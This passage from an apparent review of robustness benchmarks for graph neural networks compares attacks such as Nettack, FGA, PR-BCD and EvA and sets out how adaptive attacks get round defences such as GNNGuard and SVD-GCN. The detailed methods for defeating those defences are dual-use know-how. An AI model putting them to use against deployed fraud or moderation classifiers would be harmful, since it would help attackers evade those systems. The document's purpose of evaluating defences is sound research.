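Adding 10% noise to the links or texts during training helped against the matching kind of attack, but no version improved against both. Lei and colleagues therefore built SFT-auto, which looks for signs of an attack and adapts to them. It learns to recognise replaced text from training examples in which a node is given text from a node of another class. If more than half of a node's neighbours have embeddings with a cosine similarity below 0.5 to its own, SFT-auto treats the links as suspect and drops those neighbours. If the text looks suspect, it classifies the node from its neighbours alone. SFT-auto was more evenly robust than the other models. However, its training examples resemble the test attack, and the similarity rule would flag many unattacked nodes on a graph where linked nodes normally differ.

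Results also depend on the text encoder. GNNGuard was among the best defences against links changed after training when RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, turned the text into features. Earlier studies had tested such defences on simple word counts, which give a similarity filter much less information. The attacker in this test still used a GCN with word counts, so its features never matched the victim's. A benchmark on text graphs should therefore test at least two fixed, named encoders and include an attacker that uses the victim's encoder. It should also attack both links and text, because a ranking based on only one kind of attack would put the wrong model first for the other.

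### Graph foundation models and graph transformers

A graph foundation model trains on a collection of graphs and then adapts to new ones. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning*, tested five graph foundation models and seven older methods on 25 datasets. They used the same encoder to turn all text into features and the same nine graphs for every method that needs pretraining, but let each method adapt to new tasks in its own way. This setup is a good example for a robustness benchmark to follow, because otherwise a foundation model might look robust only because it was trained on better data.

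Their robustness test used random damage. One version added random noise to the features, with a standard deviation twice the reference scale, and the other deleted each link with probability one half. The table gives the average accuracy loss over four graphs for three of the foundation models.

| Model | Noisy features | Half the links deleted |
|---|---|---|
| GIT | 9.47 points | 3.00 points |
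| UniGraph2 | 5.23 points | 1.42 points |
| OFA | 11.98 points | 5.89 points |

DeepWalk and Node2vec, two older methods that use only the links, lost 9.63 and 9.84 points when half the links disappeared. LLaGA withstood noisy features better than missing links. As a group, the foundation models were no more robust than ordinary graph neural networks, many of which were fairly stable under both kinds of damage.

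None of this measures resistance to an attacker, and Guo and colleagues state that adaptive attacks are outside their scope. GIT lost three points when half the links were deleted at random, but that result is an upper bound on its robustness, and probably a very loose one, since changing a single well-chosen link is enough to flip over a quarter of an undefended GCN's targets on Cora. Random damage is still useful to report alongside attack results, because a model that fails under random damage will also fail against an attacker, and the gap between the two results shows how much the attacker's choices matter.

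Foundation models also add pretraining as a stage that an attacker can target. Someone who can alter the pretraining graphs may affect every later user of the model, including those whose own data are clean. Neither GRB nor GAB has a setting for this, so a benchmark that includes foundation models should state who controls the pretraining data and whether the attacker can change them.

Graph transformers are also missing from the model lists of the benchmarks by Zheng and colleagues, Ngo and colleagues, Lei and colleagues, and Guo and colleagues. These models let each node attend to many others, linked or not, and take in the links partly through extra features that describe each node's position in the graph. Changing one link can alter those features for many nodes at once, so an attack computed on a GCN may miss the most damaging changes. Adding a graph transformer to the surrogate-by-victim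 grid, as both surrogate and victim, would show whether rankings from older architectures still apply.

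## Choosing the set of attacks

An attack gives only an upper bound on a model's robustness, so a benchmark needs several attacks that search in different ways. GAB runs seven, but six compute their changes on a GCN or its simplified version, and the seventh is the near-random baseline L¹D-RND.

### How each kind of attack searches

The small example from the first section shows how the methods differ. The target scores 1, its neighbours score 1 and −0.5, and the model averages the three scores to 0.5 and predicts class A. Suppose the attacker can either link the target to a node that scores −0.3 or delete its link to the neighbour that scores 1.

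L¹D-RND uses no model and no labels. As Ngo and colleagues describe it, a coin toss decides whether each change adds or deletes a link. To add one, the attack samples nodes that have no link to the target and links the target to the one with the highest degree. To delete one, it samples the target's original neighbours and removes the link to the one whose surroundings have the largest total feature values. Attacks computed on a GCN tend not to add links to hubs, because a GCN gives little weight to a neighbour with many links, as the first section showed. A victim model that weights all neighbours equally lacks this protection against links to hubs.

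FGA trains a surrogate GCN and treats every possible link as a number that can vary between 0 and 1. It calculates how fast the loss would rise with a slight change to each number, then flips the link with the steepest rise. For larger budgets it repeats this on the altered graph. One calculation covers all links, which makes FGA fast. In the example, the slope of the average is

$$\frac{-0.3 - 0.5}{3} \approx -0.27 \ \text{for adding the link}, \qquad \frac{0.5 - 1}{3} \approx -0.17 \ \text{for deleting one}$$

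so FGA adds the link and the average falls to 0.3. Deleting the other link would have lowered it to 0.25. The slope is accurate for tiny changes, but an attacker can only add or delete a whole link. On Cora-ML, *EvA* reports several cases per node in which flipping a link moved the loss in the opposite direction to its slope.

Nettack avoids this error by calculating the effect of each whole change, which is affordable because its surrogate is a GCN without the nonlinear steps:

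$$Z = \hat{A}^2 X W$$

Here $\hat{A}$ is the table of averaging weights, $X$ holds the node features, and $W$ is a single table of learned weights. Nettack makes the change that most raises the score of the highest-scoring wrong class relative to that of the true class, then repeats until it has used up its budget. In the example, it compares 0.3 with 0.25 and deletes the link. FGA estimates each change's effect on the full GCN, whereas Nettack calculates the exact effect on a simplified one. Both make one change at a time, so they can miss changes that only work together.

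PGD adjusts all the links together. It gives each possible change a strength $p$ between 0 and 1, which it treats as the probability of making that change. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, write one step as

$$p \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(p + \alpha \nabla L(p) - \eta\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\eta$ is the amount that brings the total strength back down to the budget. Suppose the budget is 1 and a gradient step has raised three candidates to 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. Subtracting 0.25 from each, and setting the negative result to zero, leaves 0.65, 0.35 and 0, which sum to 1. At the end PGD samples whole changes from these probabilities. The gradient for each link takes into account that the others are partly in place, so PGD can favour combinations. It loses some of this advantage when it samples, because a link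 with strength 0.65 must become either present or absent.

EvA is an evolutionary search that uses no gradients. It starts with 1,024 candidate attacks, each a random list of links to flip that fits the budget, and measures the model's accuracy on the graph altered by each list. To produce each new generation, it repeatedly draws two candidates at random, keeps the better one as a parent, and splices pairs of parents together. It then replaces about 1% of the entries with new links, each touching an attacked node that the model still classifies correctly. After 500 generations, it returns the best list.

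A population-based search can find changes that work only in combination. Suppose a defended model takes the median of the scores instead of the average, and the target and its only neighbour both score 1. After one link to a node scoring −3, the median is still 1. After two, the scores are 1, 1, −3 and −3, so the median is −1 and the target is classified as B. No single link changes the median, so a greedy attack has no basis for choosing the first one, but a population of pairs may already contain the right pair.

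Injection attacks add new nodes and choose their features. TDGIA, one of the attacks in GRB, first decides where to attach the new nodes, preferring targets with few links because a new neighbour has more influence there. It then adjusts the new nodes' features by gradient steps within the permitted range. Gradients work better for features than for links because features can change gradually. Injection also lets the attacker introduce feature values that no existing node has. If the lowest score in the graph is −0.3, an attacker who can only add one link cannot lower the target's average below 0.3, whereas one who can add a node scoring −3 lowers it to −0.375.

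An attacker can also leave the links alone and edit the features of existing nodes. Ngo and colleagues ran feature versions of five attacks on undefended models on the three citation graphs. The ranking resembled that of the link attacks, with Nettack first (average rank 1.52) and FGA second (2.56), so they concentrated on link attacks. That choice is reasonable for ranking attacks on undefended models, but their result does not show that defences rank the same way under link and feature attacks. When Lei and colleagues rewrote node texts, the ranking of models nearly reversed, so a benchmark of defences needs at least one feature attack.

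### What the attack should maximise

Accuracy changes only when a prediction flips, so it has no useful gradient. Gradient attacks instead maximise a smooth substitute, usually the cross-entropy $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the model's probability for the true class. Cross-entropy is often good enough for attacking a single node, but Geisler and colleagues showed that it works badly when many nodes share one budget.

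In this example, an attacker can change the neighbourhood of only one of three nodes in a two-class problem. The table shows how much each loss would rise.

| Node | $p_y$ before and after the change | Cross-entropy | Carlini-Wagner | Tanh-margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, already misclassified | 0.05 → 0.01 | 1.61 | 0 | 0.005 |
| B, just classified correctly | 0.60 → 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
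| C, confidently correct | 0.99 → 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.40 | 0.02 |

Only the change to B lowers accuracy. An attack that maximises cross-entropy picks A, because the logarithm grows without limit as $p_y$ approaches zero. The other two losses use the scores $z_c$ that the model computes before converting them to probabilities:

$$L_{\text{CW}} = \min\Big(\max_{c \neq y} z_c - z_y,\; 0\Big), \qquad L_{\tanh} = \tanh\Big(\max_{c \neq y} z_c - z_y\Big)$$

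The Carlini-Wagner loss, which comes from research on images, stops rising once a node is misclassified, so an attack that uses it does not target A. But the loss rises as much for progress on a node classified with high confidence as on one classified with low confidence, and the attack targets C. The tanh function is steep near zero and flat at both ends, so an attack that uses the tanh-margin loss concentrates on nodes close to the decision boundary and targets B.

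Geisler and colleagues observed the same problem in real attacks. When they attacked a one-layer GCN on PubMed with a budget of 1% of the links, the attack using cross-entropy used much of that budget on nodes that the model already got wrong. In some attacks the loss rose steadily while accuracy first fell and then recovered almost to its level on the clean graph.

They also tried masked cross-entropy, which counts only the correctly classified nodes. In a greedy gradient attack on PubMed, it lowered accuracy twice as much as ordinary cross-entropy, but it hardly helped in PGD. Once a node is misclassified, masked cross-entropy stops strengthening the links responsible, while PGD still subtracts $\eta$ from their strength at each step. After a few steps the node is correctly classified again, and its prediction can oscillate. The tanh-margin loss keeps rising slightly after a node crosses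 the decision boundary, which keeps those links in place.

EvA can minimise accuracy directly because it needs no gradient. On Cora-ML with a 10% budget, the same evolutionary search left a GCN with 68.75% accuracy when it maximised cross-entropy and 41.99% when it minimised accuracy. For a single target, accuracy is either 0 or 1 and cannot guide the search, so EvA uses the tanh-margin loss instead.

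The choice of loss alone can therefore change which of two attacks looks stronger. A benchmark should publish the loss each attack uses and allow every gradient attack on a whole test set to use the tanh-margin loss.

### How unstable the rankings are

Nettack leads on homophilous graphs but not on heterophilous ones, and its lead is also less consistent against defended models. FGA was the strongest attack against ElasticGNN, with an average rank of 2.47, but the second weakest against GARNET, with an average rank of 5.27. L¹D-RND ranked last of the seven attacks against Jaccard filtering but second against GARNET, and it was the best attack in 26 of 30 tests against GRAND.

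L¹D-RND was the best attack in 19 of 45 evasion tests and 18 of 45 poisoning tests on defended models. Such frequent wins by a near-random method suggest a problem with the defences, the other attacks or the way GAB applies them.

Some of these wins mean little, because ranks don't reflect the size of the gap. With one change on Cora after training, the seven attacks misled GNNGuard on between 6.27% and 8.40% of the targets. That range is about 2 points, and the standard deviations were 2.6 to 5 points. Averaging ranks gives such a gap the same weight as the 60-point gap between FGA and Nettack against a GCN on Squirrel.

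Ngo and colleagues offer two explanations for the success of L¹D-RND. The first is that links to hubs are harmful in themselves. The second is that defences are designed for sophisticated attacks and generalise poorly to simple ones. A third possibility is that the other attacks, which are computed on a GCN, transfer badly to models that work differently. L¹D-RND avoids this problem because it uses no surrogate.

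The results for undefended models favour the third explanation. With one change after training, L¹D-RND was the best attack on PNA, which has no defence, and misled it on 33.20% of the targets on Cora and 39.33% on CiteSeer. Against an undefended GCN on Cora, it misled the model on only 13.20% of the targets and came last. If defences were the reason, L¹D-RND should have done poorly on both models.

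The same pattern appears on ogbn-arxiv, where GAB compared L¹D-RND with PR-BCD, a version of PGD for large graphs, on victims without defences. PR-BCD beat L¹D-RND in 9 of 10 tests when the victim was a GCN, like PR-BCD's surrogate, but L¹D-RND won 8 of 10 when the victim was GraphSAGE. With three changes after training, for instance, PR-BCD misled the GCN on 38% of the targets and GraphSAGE on 22%, while L¹D-RND reached 36% and 33.33%.

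L¹D-RND was no more successful against GNNGuard than against an ordinary GCN. On Cora, its success rate fell from 13.20% against the GCN to 6.27% against GNNGuard. FGA's fell much further, from 27.87% to 6.67%, which made the L¹D-RND baseline look competitive.

Geisler and colleagues computed PR-BCD directly on the victim and found it slightly stronger than Nettack on every architecture and budget they tried on Cora-ML. In GAB, which computes both attacks on surrogates, Nettack is usually stronger.

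Ngo and colleagues also fitted PR-BCD to a defended model and found only marginal differences from the version that used a GCN surrogate, which is evidence against poor transfer. But the comparison on homophilous graphs took 900 runs, enough for only one defended model if both versions ran before and after training. It also tested only one kind of attack, and a gradient attack such as PR-BCD can fail even with full access to the model.

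Hubs also matter. L¹D-RND did better than purely random changes in 84% of settings, by 5.15 points on average and by 13.4 points on GRAND. A version that only added links to hubs often beat the full attack. GRAND spreads features across up to eight links, so a link to a hub probably exposes the target to a large part of the graph.

Hub damage and poor transfer are partly the same problem. A GCN surrogate discounts hubs, so attacks computed on it miss links that would harm models that weight neighbours differently. A benchmark could test this by computing FGA and Nettack on a surrogate that weights all neighbours equally. If they then outperformed L¹D-RND on GraphSAGE and PNA, the GCN surrogate would be the cause of their poor transfer.

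### What EvA adds to gradient attacks

*EvA* compares its evolutionary search with PR-BCD in inductive evasion tests. Training, validation and test nodes each make up 10% of the graph, and the results are averages over five random splits. The budget is a percentage of the links that touch the attacked nodes. Both attacks work directly on the victim model, but PR-BCD needs its gradients, while EvA needs only its predictions. The table gives the accuracy after an attack with a 10% budget.

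| Graph | Victim | PR-BCD | EvA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | GCN | 58.51% | 41.99% |
| CiteSeer | GCN | 74.29% | 58.33% |
| PubMed | GCN | 55.54% | 42.93% |
| PubMed | GAT | 49.87% | 33.62% |
| Cora-ML | GCN, adversarially trained with PR-BCD | 64.06% | 49.11% |

Across its experiments, EvA lowered accuracy by about 11 points more than the best earlier attack. The gain was smaller on Amazon-Computers, a network of products that people buy together, where accuracy was 60.13% under EvA and 61.99% under PR-BCD. That difference is half of EvA's standard deviation of 3.72 points.

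Both attacks used most of their budget on nodes with few links, but EvA used more of it than the other attack on nodes with many links and on nodes that the model classified confidently. A greedy method rarely targets such nodes, because a single change there has little effect.

Part of EvA's advantage comes from using more computation. With its standard settings, it evaluates 1,024 candidates in each of 500 generations, or 512,000 altered graphs, while PR-BCD takes 600 gradient steps. On PubMed, the two performed comparably when both had less than a minute. EvA improved with more time or memory, but PR-BCD hardly did. A benchmark with a short time limit could therefore miss EvA's advantage.

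Gradient attacks are still worth including. For single targets, the gradient attack PR-BCD was better than EvA when only one change was allowed, and EvA was better with two or more. With up to ten changes allowed per node on Cora-ML, PR-BCD failed on 16 nodes and EvA on two.

The table also shows that a benchmark with only gradient attacks would overstate robustness. It would report 64.06% accuracy for the adversarially trained GCN, although an attack within the same budget can reduce it to 49.11%. It would still rank the two models correctly here, since adversarial training raised accuracy by 5.6 points against PR-BCD and by 7.1 points against EvA. The ranking may be wrong for a defence that makes gradients uninformative, since such a defence can stop PR-BCD without stopping EvA.

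EvA's results do not carry over directly to GRB or GAB. GAB's attacker has no access to the victim model, and GRB's attacker can query it only a limited number of times, presumably far fewer than 512,000. An attacker in GAB would have to run EvA on a surrogate, where its more thorough search might overfit to the surrogate and transfer as badly as PR-BCD. EvA best suits tests where the attacker knows the model. In tests that use a surrogate, the benchmark should measure how well EvA transfers before relying on it.

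### Admitting an attack to the benchmark

The suite should start with two fast baselines, purely random changes and L¹D-RND. On Cora, attacking 50 targets with one change each took 0.17 seconds with L¹D-RND, about 20 seconds with Nettack and 111 seconds with PGD. If an optimised attack does not beat both baselines against some model, the benchmark should report that the attack failed there, and should not count the low misclassification rate as evidence that the model is robust.

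Beyond the baselines, the suite needs at least one attack from each family that the attacker's permissions allow. For a benchmark of link changes, that means a gradient attack, an attack such as Nettack that runs an exact search on a linear surrogate, and a search that uses only the model's predictions. If the attacker can add nodes or edit features, the suite also needs attacks that do so. GOttack, which speeds up Nettack's search by considering fewer links, adds less variety than an attack from another family would.

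The suite should give every attack the same number of trial settings, chosen on validation nodes, and the same range of losses. A default setting that suits one graph may make an attack look weak on another. GAB tries 243 combinations of settings for each surrogate model but describes no comparable search over the attacks' own settings, such as PGD's step size. The suite should also report results at two or more time limits, because the ranking of EvA and PR-BCD depends on the limit.

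The suite should then judge a model by all the attacks together. For attacks on single nodes, let $s_{a,v}$ be 1 if attack $a$ makes the victim misclassify node $v$ and 0 otherwise. The combined misclassification rate of a set of attacks $\mathcal{A}$ on the targets $T$ is

$$R(\mathcal{A}) = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{v \in T} \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} s_{a,v}$$

so a node counts as misclassified if any attack succeeds. Suppose that, of five targets, Nettack flips the first and second, FGA the second and third, and L¹D-RND only the fifth. No attack alone exceeds 40%, but the combined rate is 80%. All attacks must face the same trained victim and the same nodes for this to work. Average rates per attack, like those GAB reports, are not enough to calculate it.

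When attacks target a whole test set, the benchmark should report the model's lowest accuracy under any single attack. It cannot add up the nodes whose predictions different attacks flip, because each attack uses the full budget on its own altered graph.

Under poisoning, the combined rate also includes chance errors from retraining, because a new model is trained for each of the seven attacks. The benchmark should therefore do seven control runs on the clean graph and report their combined rate beside the one under attack.

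The combined rate also provides a test for new attacks. The contribution of attack $a$ is

$$R(\mathcal{A} \cup \{a\}) - R(\mathcal{A})$$

In the example, a new attack that flips the first three targets would have the highest individual rate, 60%, but it would not raise the combined rate, because Nettack and FGA together already flip all three. An attack that flips only the fourth target would raise the combined rate to 100%. A benchmark should admit the second attack before the first if the increase exceeds the variation between random seeds and holds for more than one victim model.

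## Testing each defence with attacks designed against it

A defence can withstand every attack computed on another model and still fail against an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of that defence. Benchmark designers disagree about whether to include adaptive attacks, and the choice can change which defences appear to work.

### How a defence can pass every transfer attack

An attack computed on a GCN searches for the changes that harm a GCN most, which on a citation network are mostly new links between papers with little in common. GNNGuard removes such links, and a small example shows what happens when the attacker knows this.

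Suppose every paper contains 20 distinct words, and the target has two honest neighbours that each share six words with it. GNNGuard scores the similarity of two papers as the number of words they share divided by 20. It cuts every link that scores below 0.1 and divides the remaining scores by their total. The published code then replaces each result with its exponential, which narrows the differences between neighbours. The table shows what share of the neighbours' combined weight the attacker's node receives after the division and after the exponential, before a final normalisation.

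| Words the attacker's node shares with the target | Similarity | Share after dividing by the total | Share after the exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 or 0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.10 | 14% | 27% |
| 6 | 0.30 | 33% | 33% |

A transfer attack has no effect if it links the target to a paper that shares no words with it. An attacker who knows the defence's rule can instead choose a paper from another class that shares two words with the target, and that paper then receives about a quarter of the total weight given to the target's neighbours.

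Mujkanovic and colleagues found that many defences are designed around a known attack. The designers examine the links that an attack such as Nettack adds, find a property that separates them from ordinary links, and write a rule that removes links with that property. Testing the defence with Nettack then shows only that the rule works on the kind of link it was written to remove. Other defences add a term to the training loss that rewards some property of a clean graph, and an attacker can add the same term to the attack's loss to cancel the benefit.

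Image recognition had the same problem earlier. Researchers circumvented ten methods for detecting attacks, and later broke seven of nine defences. Those seven had relied, often unintentionally, on making gradients useless to the attacker.

### The six steps

Mujkanovic and colleagues describe a general procedure for designing an adaptive attack.

1. **Understand the defence.** An attacker facing a filter should search only among links that pass it. A defence that changes the training or the architecture calls for a different attack.
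2. **Probe for obvious weaknesses.** The tester tries altered graphs made for related models, and a search that needs no gradients. Their greedy brute-force attack on a single target tries every possible link change at the target or its direct neighbours, keeps the most damaging one, and repeats. It runs the defended model itself, so it adapts to any defence.
3. **Attack by gradient.** The tester computes gradients on the defended model. FGA is a good start because it needs only one gradient calculation, and PGD follows. Poisoning calls for attacks that differentiate through training.
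4. **Repair the gradients.** Some components of a defence have no useful gradient, or produce gradients that explode or vanish. The tester replaces or removes them while searching for the attack, then measures the result on the complete, unmodified defence.
5. **Adjust the loss.** For a whole test set, they used the tanh-margin loss or a margin computed on probabilities. For single nodes they used the plain classification margin.
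6. **Tune the attack.** The number of steps, the step size and the optimiser all matter. Metattack, for example, often became stronger when the model inside it trained with plain gradient descent instead of Adam, a popular optimiser.

The attacks had to be adapted in quite different ways for the seven defences in the study. SVD-GCN rebuilds the graph from its strongest link patterns, and Soft-Median-GDC replaces the average with a smooth version of the median.

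| Defence | What the attack needed |
|---|---|
| Jaccard filtering | Nettack and the brute-force search consider only links that pass the filter; gradient attacks need no change |
| SVD-GCN | A stand-in for the step that rebuilds the graph |
| RobustGCN | Nothing for evasion; for poisoning, a larger stabilising constant (0.01 instead of 0.00000001) |
| ProGNN | Several models with different random seeds, one training term dropped, random restarts, and a starting point taken from an attack on a GCN |
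| GNNGuard | A larger stabilising constant, and a rearranged filter that leaves every possible link with a gradient |
| GRAND | For poisoning, one random copy of the data per training round, a fixed random seed, and a starting point taken from an attack on ProGNN |
| Soft-Median-GDC | Distances to all nodes instead of neighbours only, so that absent links also have gradients, and a starting point taken from another attack |

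GNNGuard shows why the fourth step matters. Its filter sets the weight of a dissimilar pair to zero, so a gradient computed through the published code is also zero for that pair. After the first layer, GNNGuard compares features that depend on the links, so a pair that fails the filter now might pass it after a few other changes, but a zero gradient will not lead an attack to try that pair.

Designing an attack against a specific defence takes a moderate amount of time. The first working attack on Jaccard filtering took about half an hour, and the first on SVD-GCN took three days.

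### Breaking SVD-GCN

SVD-GCN defends against Nettack by discarding the weak patterns in a graph's links, which Nettack's changes mostly affect. It decomposes the adjacency matrix $A$ into eigenvectors, keeps the strongest $r$ of them (50 in the 2022 study), and runs an ordinary GCN on the result. Nettack therefore wastes most of its budget on changes that this truncation removes. Gradient attacks also struggle, because a small change in the graph can greatly change the computed eigenvectors, which makes the gradients unstable.

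Mujkanovic and colleagues avoided differentiating through that calculation. They wrote the attacked graph as $A + \delta A$, where $\delta A$ holds only the attacker's changes, and estimated how much of each change would survive. If $v_k(i)$ is the entry for node $i$ in the $k$-th strongest pattern, the survival weight of a link between nodes $i$ and $j$ is

$$W_{ij} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\sum_{k=1}^{r} v_k(i)^2 + \sum_{k=1}^{r} v_k(j)^2\right)$$

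They then replaced the low-rank step, written LRA, with

$$\mathrm{LRA}(A + \delta A) \approx \mathrm{LRA}(A) + \delta A \circ W$$

where $\circ$ multiplies the two tables entry by entry. The attacker computes $\mathrm{LRA}(A)$ and $W$ once from the clean graph, so the only part left to differentiate is a simple product. The replacement assumes that the attack leaves the directions of the strongest patterns roughly unchanged, which they found to be true in practice.

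A graph of two separate hubs, each linked to ten nodes that have no other links, shows what the weights measure. Its four strongest patterns reproduce the graph exactly. The sum of squares is 1 for a hub and 0.1 for an outer node, which gives these weights for a new link between the two groups:

| New link | Weight $W$ |
|---|---|
| Hub to hub | 1 |
| Hub to outer node | 0.55 |
| Outer node to outer node | 0.1 |

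The exact low-rank step keeps all of the link between the hubs and about 22% of the link between two outer nodes. The weights are therefore only approximate, but an attacker can use them to find the right links. An attacker who knows this adds links between hubs, and the strongest attacks on SVD-GCN did connect nodes that had very many links.

The same weights can improve attacks that use no gradients. Mujkanovic and colleagues added $\log W_{ij}$ to Nettack's score for each link and skipped every link with a weight below 0.2 in the brute-force search.

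Under the new attack, SVD-GCN's accuracy on Cora ML fell to 24% in one of the two global settings and 9% in the other, with budgets of 5% of the links for evasion and 2.5% for poisoning. The paper that introduced SVD-GCN had already tested it with an adaptive attack. That attack produced a graph full of fractional links, which the usual rules forbid, yet it did less damage than the new attack, which kept to the rules. One failed adaptive attack is therefore weak evidence that a defence works.

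The idea behind the defence was also doubtful. Discarding the weak patterns does not reliably remove an attack, because effective attacks on an ordinary GCN sometimes change the strong patterns too.

### What the 2022 study found

Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 published defences into categories and chose seven, one from most categories and usually the most cited. They fixed the choice before running any experiment, so they could not pick the defences that were easiest to break. They tested all seven on Cora ML and CiteSeer, with five random splits of 10% training, 10% validation and 80% test nodes. Each defence faced evasion and poisoning attacks, both against single nodes and against the whole test set. The budget was up to 200% of the target's links for attacks on a single node, and up to 15% of all links for attacks on the test set.

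For each budget, they kept the strongest result from all their attacks, including the altered graphs made to attack other defences. They compared this with transfer attacks computed on a GCN with common settings. For single nodes, they used Nettack. For whole test sets, they ran several attacks and transferred the one that damaged the GCN most, which probably made this baseline stronger than those in most earlier papers.

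Adaptive attacks lowered the robustness scores, which summarise accuracy over a range of attack budgets, by 40% on average. The drop was statistically significant in 85% of cases.

In the global setting, almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN, and most of the others did about as well as it. Against attacks on single nodes, most defences helped little or not at all. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept some of their advantage in some settings, but less than originally reported.

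This comparison used a strong undefended GCN, tuned for robustness as the defences were. It had 64 hidden units instead of 16 and a stronger penalty on large weights, and it was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. A defence that beats a GCN with default settings may not beat this one.

The scores for the GCN and the defences are both upper bounds on robustness. Several research groups have spent years designing attacks for the GCN, whereas the attacks on the defences were new, so the GCN's bound is probably closer to its true robustness. Better attacks are therefore more likely to lower the defences' scores than the GCN's.

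The study also tested how well attacks transferred by computing a global attack on each model and applying it to all the others, for both evasion and poisoning. In 15 of 16 cases, the attack made for a model damaged it most, though some transferred attacks came close, especially those computed on ProGNN.

Adapting an attack to a defence involves more than access to the defence's weights. Nettack rarely became stronger when it used the defended model's weights instead of a separate surrogate's, but it became much stronger once it accounted for a defence's filter or low-rank step. The strongest attacks also differed between defences. Most added links, but deletions were unusually useful against GNNGuard, GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC, and the links added against GNNGuard joined nodes with very similar features.

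These results cover only changes to links. Six of the seven defences are not designed to resist changes to features. SVD-GCN is, but in preliminary tests it hardly improved on an undefended GCN, even under transferred feature attacks.

### The disagreement with GAB

Ngo and colleagues judged some defences much more favourably. On the three citation graphs, GNNGuard's average misclassification rate was 5.46% with one change allowed and 17.61% with five. The rates for RobustGCN, the weakest defence in that comparison, were 28.76% and 55.57%. None of the attacks used for these figures was adapted to the defence being tested.

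They chose this deliberately because they consider full access to the model a strong and often unrealistic assumption. Their introduction nevertheless cites the 2022 study's warning about neglecting adaptive attacks.

Their one partial test covered two defences, ElasticGNN and RobustGCN. It compared PR-BCD computed on the defended model with the usual version computed on a GCN, and they call the differences marginal. The table shows some of the misclassification rates for attacks made after training.

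| Defence and graph | PR-BCD computed on | One change | Two changes | Three changes | Five changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustGCN, Cora | The defence | 27.73% | 49.33% | 56.13% | 62.93% |
| | A GCN | 32.40% | 58.00% | 62.00% | 64.93% |
| ElasticGNN, Cora | The defence | 24.80% | 30.67% | 37.87% | 50.13% |
| | A GCN | 24.67% | 32.00% | 41.60% | 50.40% |
| RobustGCN, Squirrel | The defence | 37.73% | 46.40% | 46.27% | 47.73% |
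| | A GCN | 35.47% | 41.47% | 45.20% | 49.07% |

On Cora, the adaptive attack computed on RobustGCN did less damage than the GCN version in all ten tests, which covered five budgets before and after training. The differences were large, for example 8.67 points with two changes made after training. An attacker who knows the defence can always run the GCN version as well and keep the better result, so this knowledge cannot make a competent attacker weaker. The adaptive attack must have missed effective changes that the GCN version found.

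The cause is unclear. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that an ordinary gradient attack was enough against RobustGCN after training, so a broken gradient is not the obvious explanation. The loss or the step size may have suited the GCN better. RobustGCN also draws random samples when it computes its output, which can make gradients noisy.

The result is also uncertain because the labels are inconsistent. The caption for the citation graphs says "NA" marks the adaptive version, while the main text and the caption for the Wikipedia graphs say it means non-adaptive. The table above follows the main text. If the citation-graph caption were right, knowing the defence would have added as much as 8.67 points on Cora, which is more than a marginal gain.

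Under either reading, the experiment provides no evidence about GNNGuard, because Ngo and colleagues did not include it. They tested two defences that a GCN-based transfer attack already damages badly. With two changes on Cora, that attack misled RobustGCN on 58.00% of the targets, compared with 53.87% for the undefended GCN. Knowledge of the defence can add little to a transfer attack that succeeds this often, but it could add much more against GNNGuard, where nearly all transfer attacks fail.

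### What could explain it

The two studies differ in their targets, budgets, baselines and attackers.

GAB attacks single nodes, while the claim that almost half of the defences perform worse than a GCN concerns attacks on a whole test set. This difference can explain only part of the disagreement, because the 2022 study also attacked single nodes and still found that adaptive attacks did clearly more damage than Nettack and that most defences improved little on the GCN.

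Small attack budgets alone cannot explain the result either. The two studies' budgets overlap for nodes with few links. GAB's small budgets protect its targets with many links, but they also protect them in the undefended GCN, so they do not explain why GNNGuard does so much better.

GAB tuned its baseline GCN for clean accuracy, while Mujkanovic and colleagues (2022) tuned theirs for robustness, and neither study lets us measure the effect of this difference. Some of GNNGuard's lead in GAB might disappear against the stronger GCN. Tuning GNNGuard would probably change less, because Mujkanovic and colleagues could not improve much on its default settings.

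Attacks on GNNGuard most likely had low success rates because the attacker did not know about the filter. FGA lost about three quarters of its success on Cora, as one would expect if most of the links it chose failed the filter. A trial by Mujkanovic and colleagues also supports this explanation. They used PR-BCD on ogbn-arxiv to attack a GCN that deletes links between dissimilar nodes. The filter gave some protection when the attack ignored it, but when the attack took it into account, the defended model did slightly worse than the plain GCN. The trial used one random seed and a simpler filter than GNNGuard's, so the evidence is only suggestive.

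GAB's data cannot show whether the filter's gradients also matter, because neither ElasticGNN nor RobustGCN has a hard filter. If a gradient attack on GNNGuard's published code fails, the defence may be robust or the filter may be masking its gradients, and the misclassification rate would look the same in both cases.

The brute-force search would distinguish between these explanations, because it needs no gradients and always runs the real defence. For a target with four neighbours on Cora, it has to test about 13,500 possible link changes per step. Attacking fifty such targets with five changes each would take at most 3.4 million predictions by a small model, which is feasible. If GNNGuard's misclassification rate stayed near 8% with one change, GAB's ranking would hold even against an informed attacker at that budget. If it rose close to the GCN's rate, the ranking would apply only to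 attackers who ignore the filter. Running PR-BCD on the same targets, with and without repaired gradients, would then show how much the repair contributes.

### Which attacker a benchmark should use

Ngo and colleagues are right that few real attackers have full access to a model. A fraudster who registers fake accounts on a platform cannot see the detector's weights or compute gradients on it, and may not know that a defence exists. An estimate of the damage he could do should assume an attacker with the same limited knowledge, because a worst-case figure would overstate the damage.

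But testing against a limited attacker is a poor way to tell whether a defence works. Researchers publish defences together with their code, so an attacker can learn a defence's rule without seeing the platform's weights. In the GNNGuard example above, knowing that the model prefers similar neighbours is enough to choose a better link. A defence that withstands an informed attacker is also more likely to withstand future attacks, so its users are less likely to have to replace it after each new one.

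For each defence, a benchmark should report both accuracy under the limited attacker in its specification and accuracy under the strongest adaptive attack found. A large difference means that the protection depends on the attacker's limited knowledge, and users can then judge how long that limit is likely to last.

The limited attacker should also be capable. Without knowing which defence a platform uses, an attacker can still compute an attack on several well-known defences instead of on a GCN. In the 2022 study, combined poisoning attacks computed on RobustGCN and ProGNN transferred to every model nearly as well as the strongest transfer attack. This attacker follows GAB's rule that neither side knows the other's model, but is probably much stronger than any of GAB's attackers.

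### The altered graphs as a minimum test

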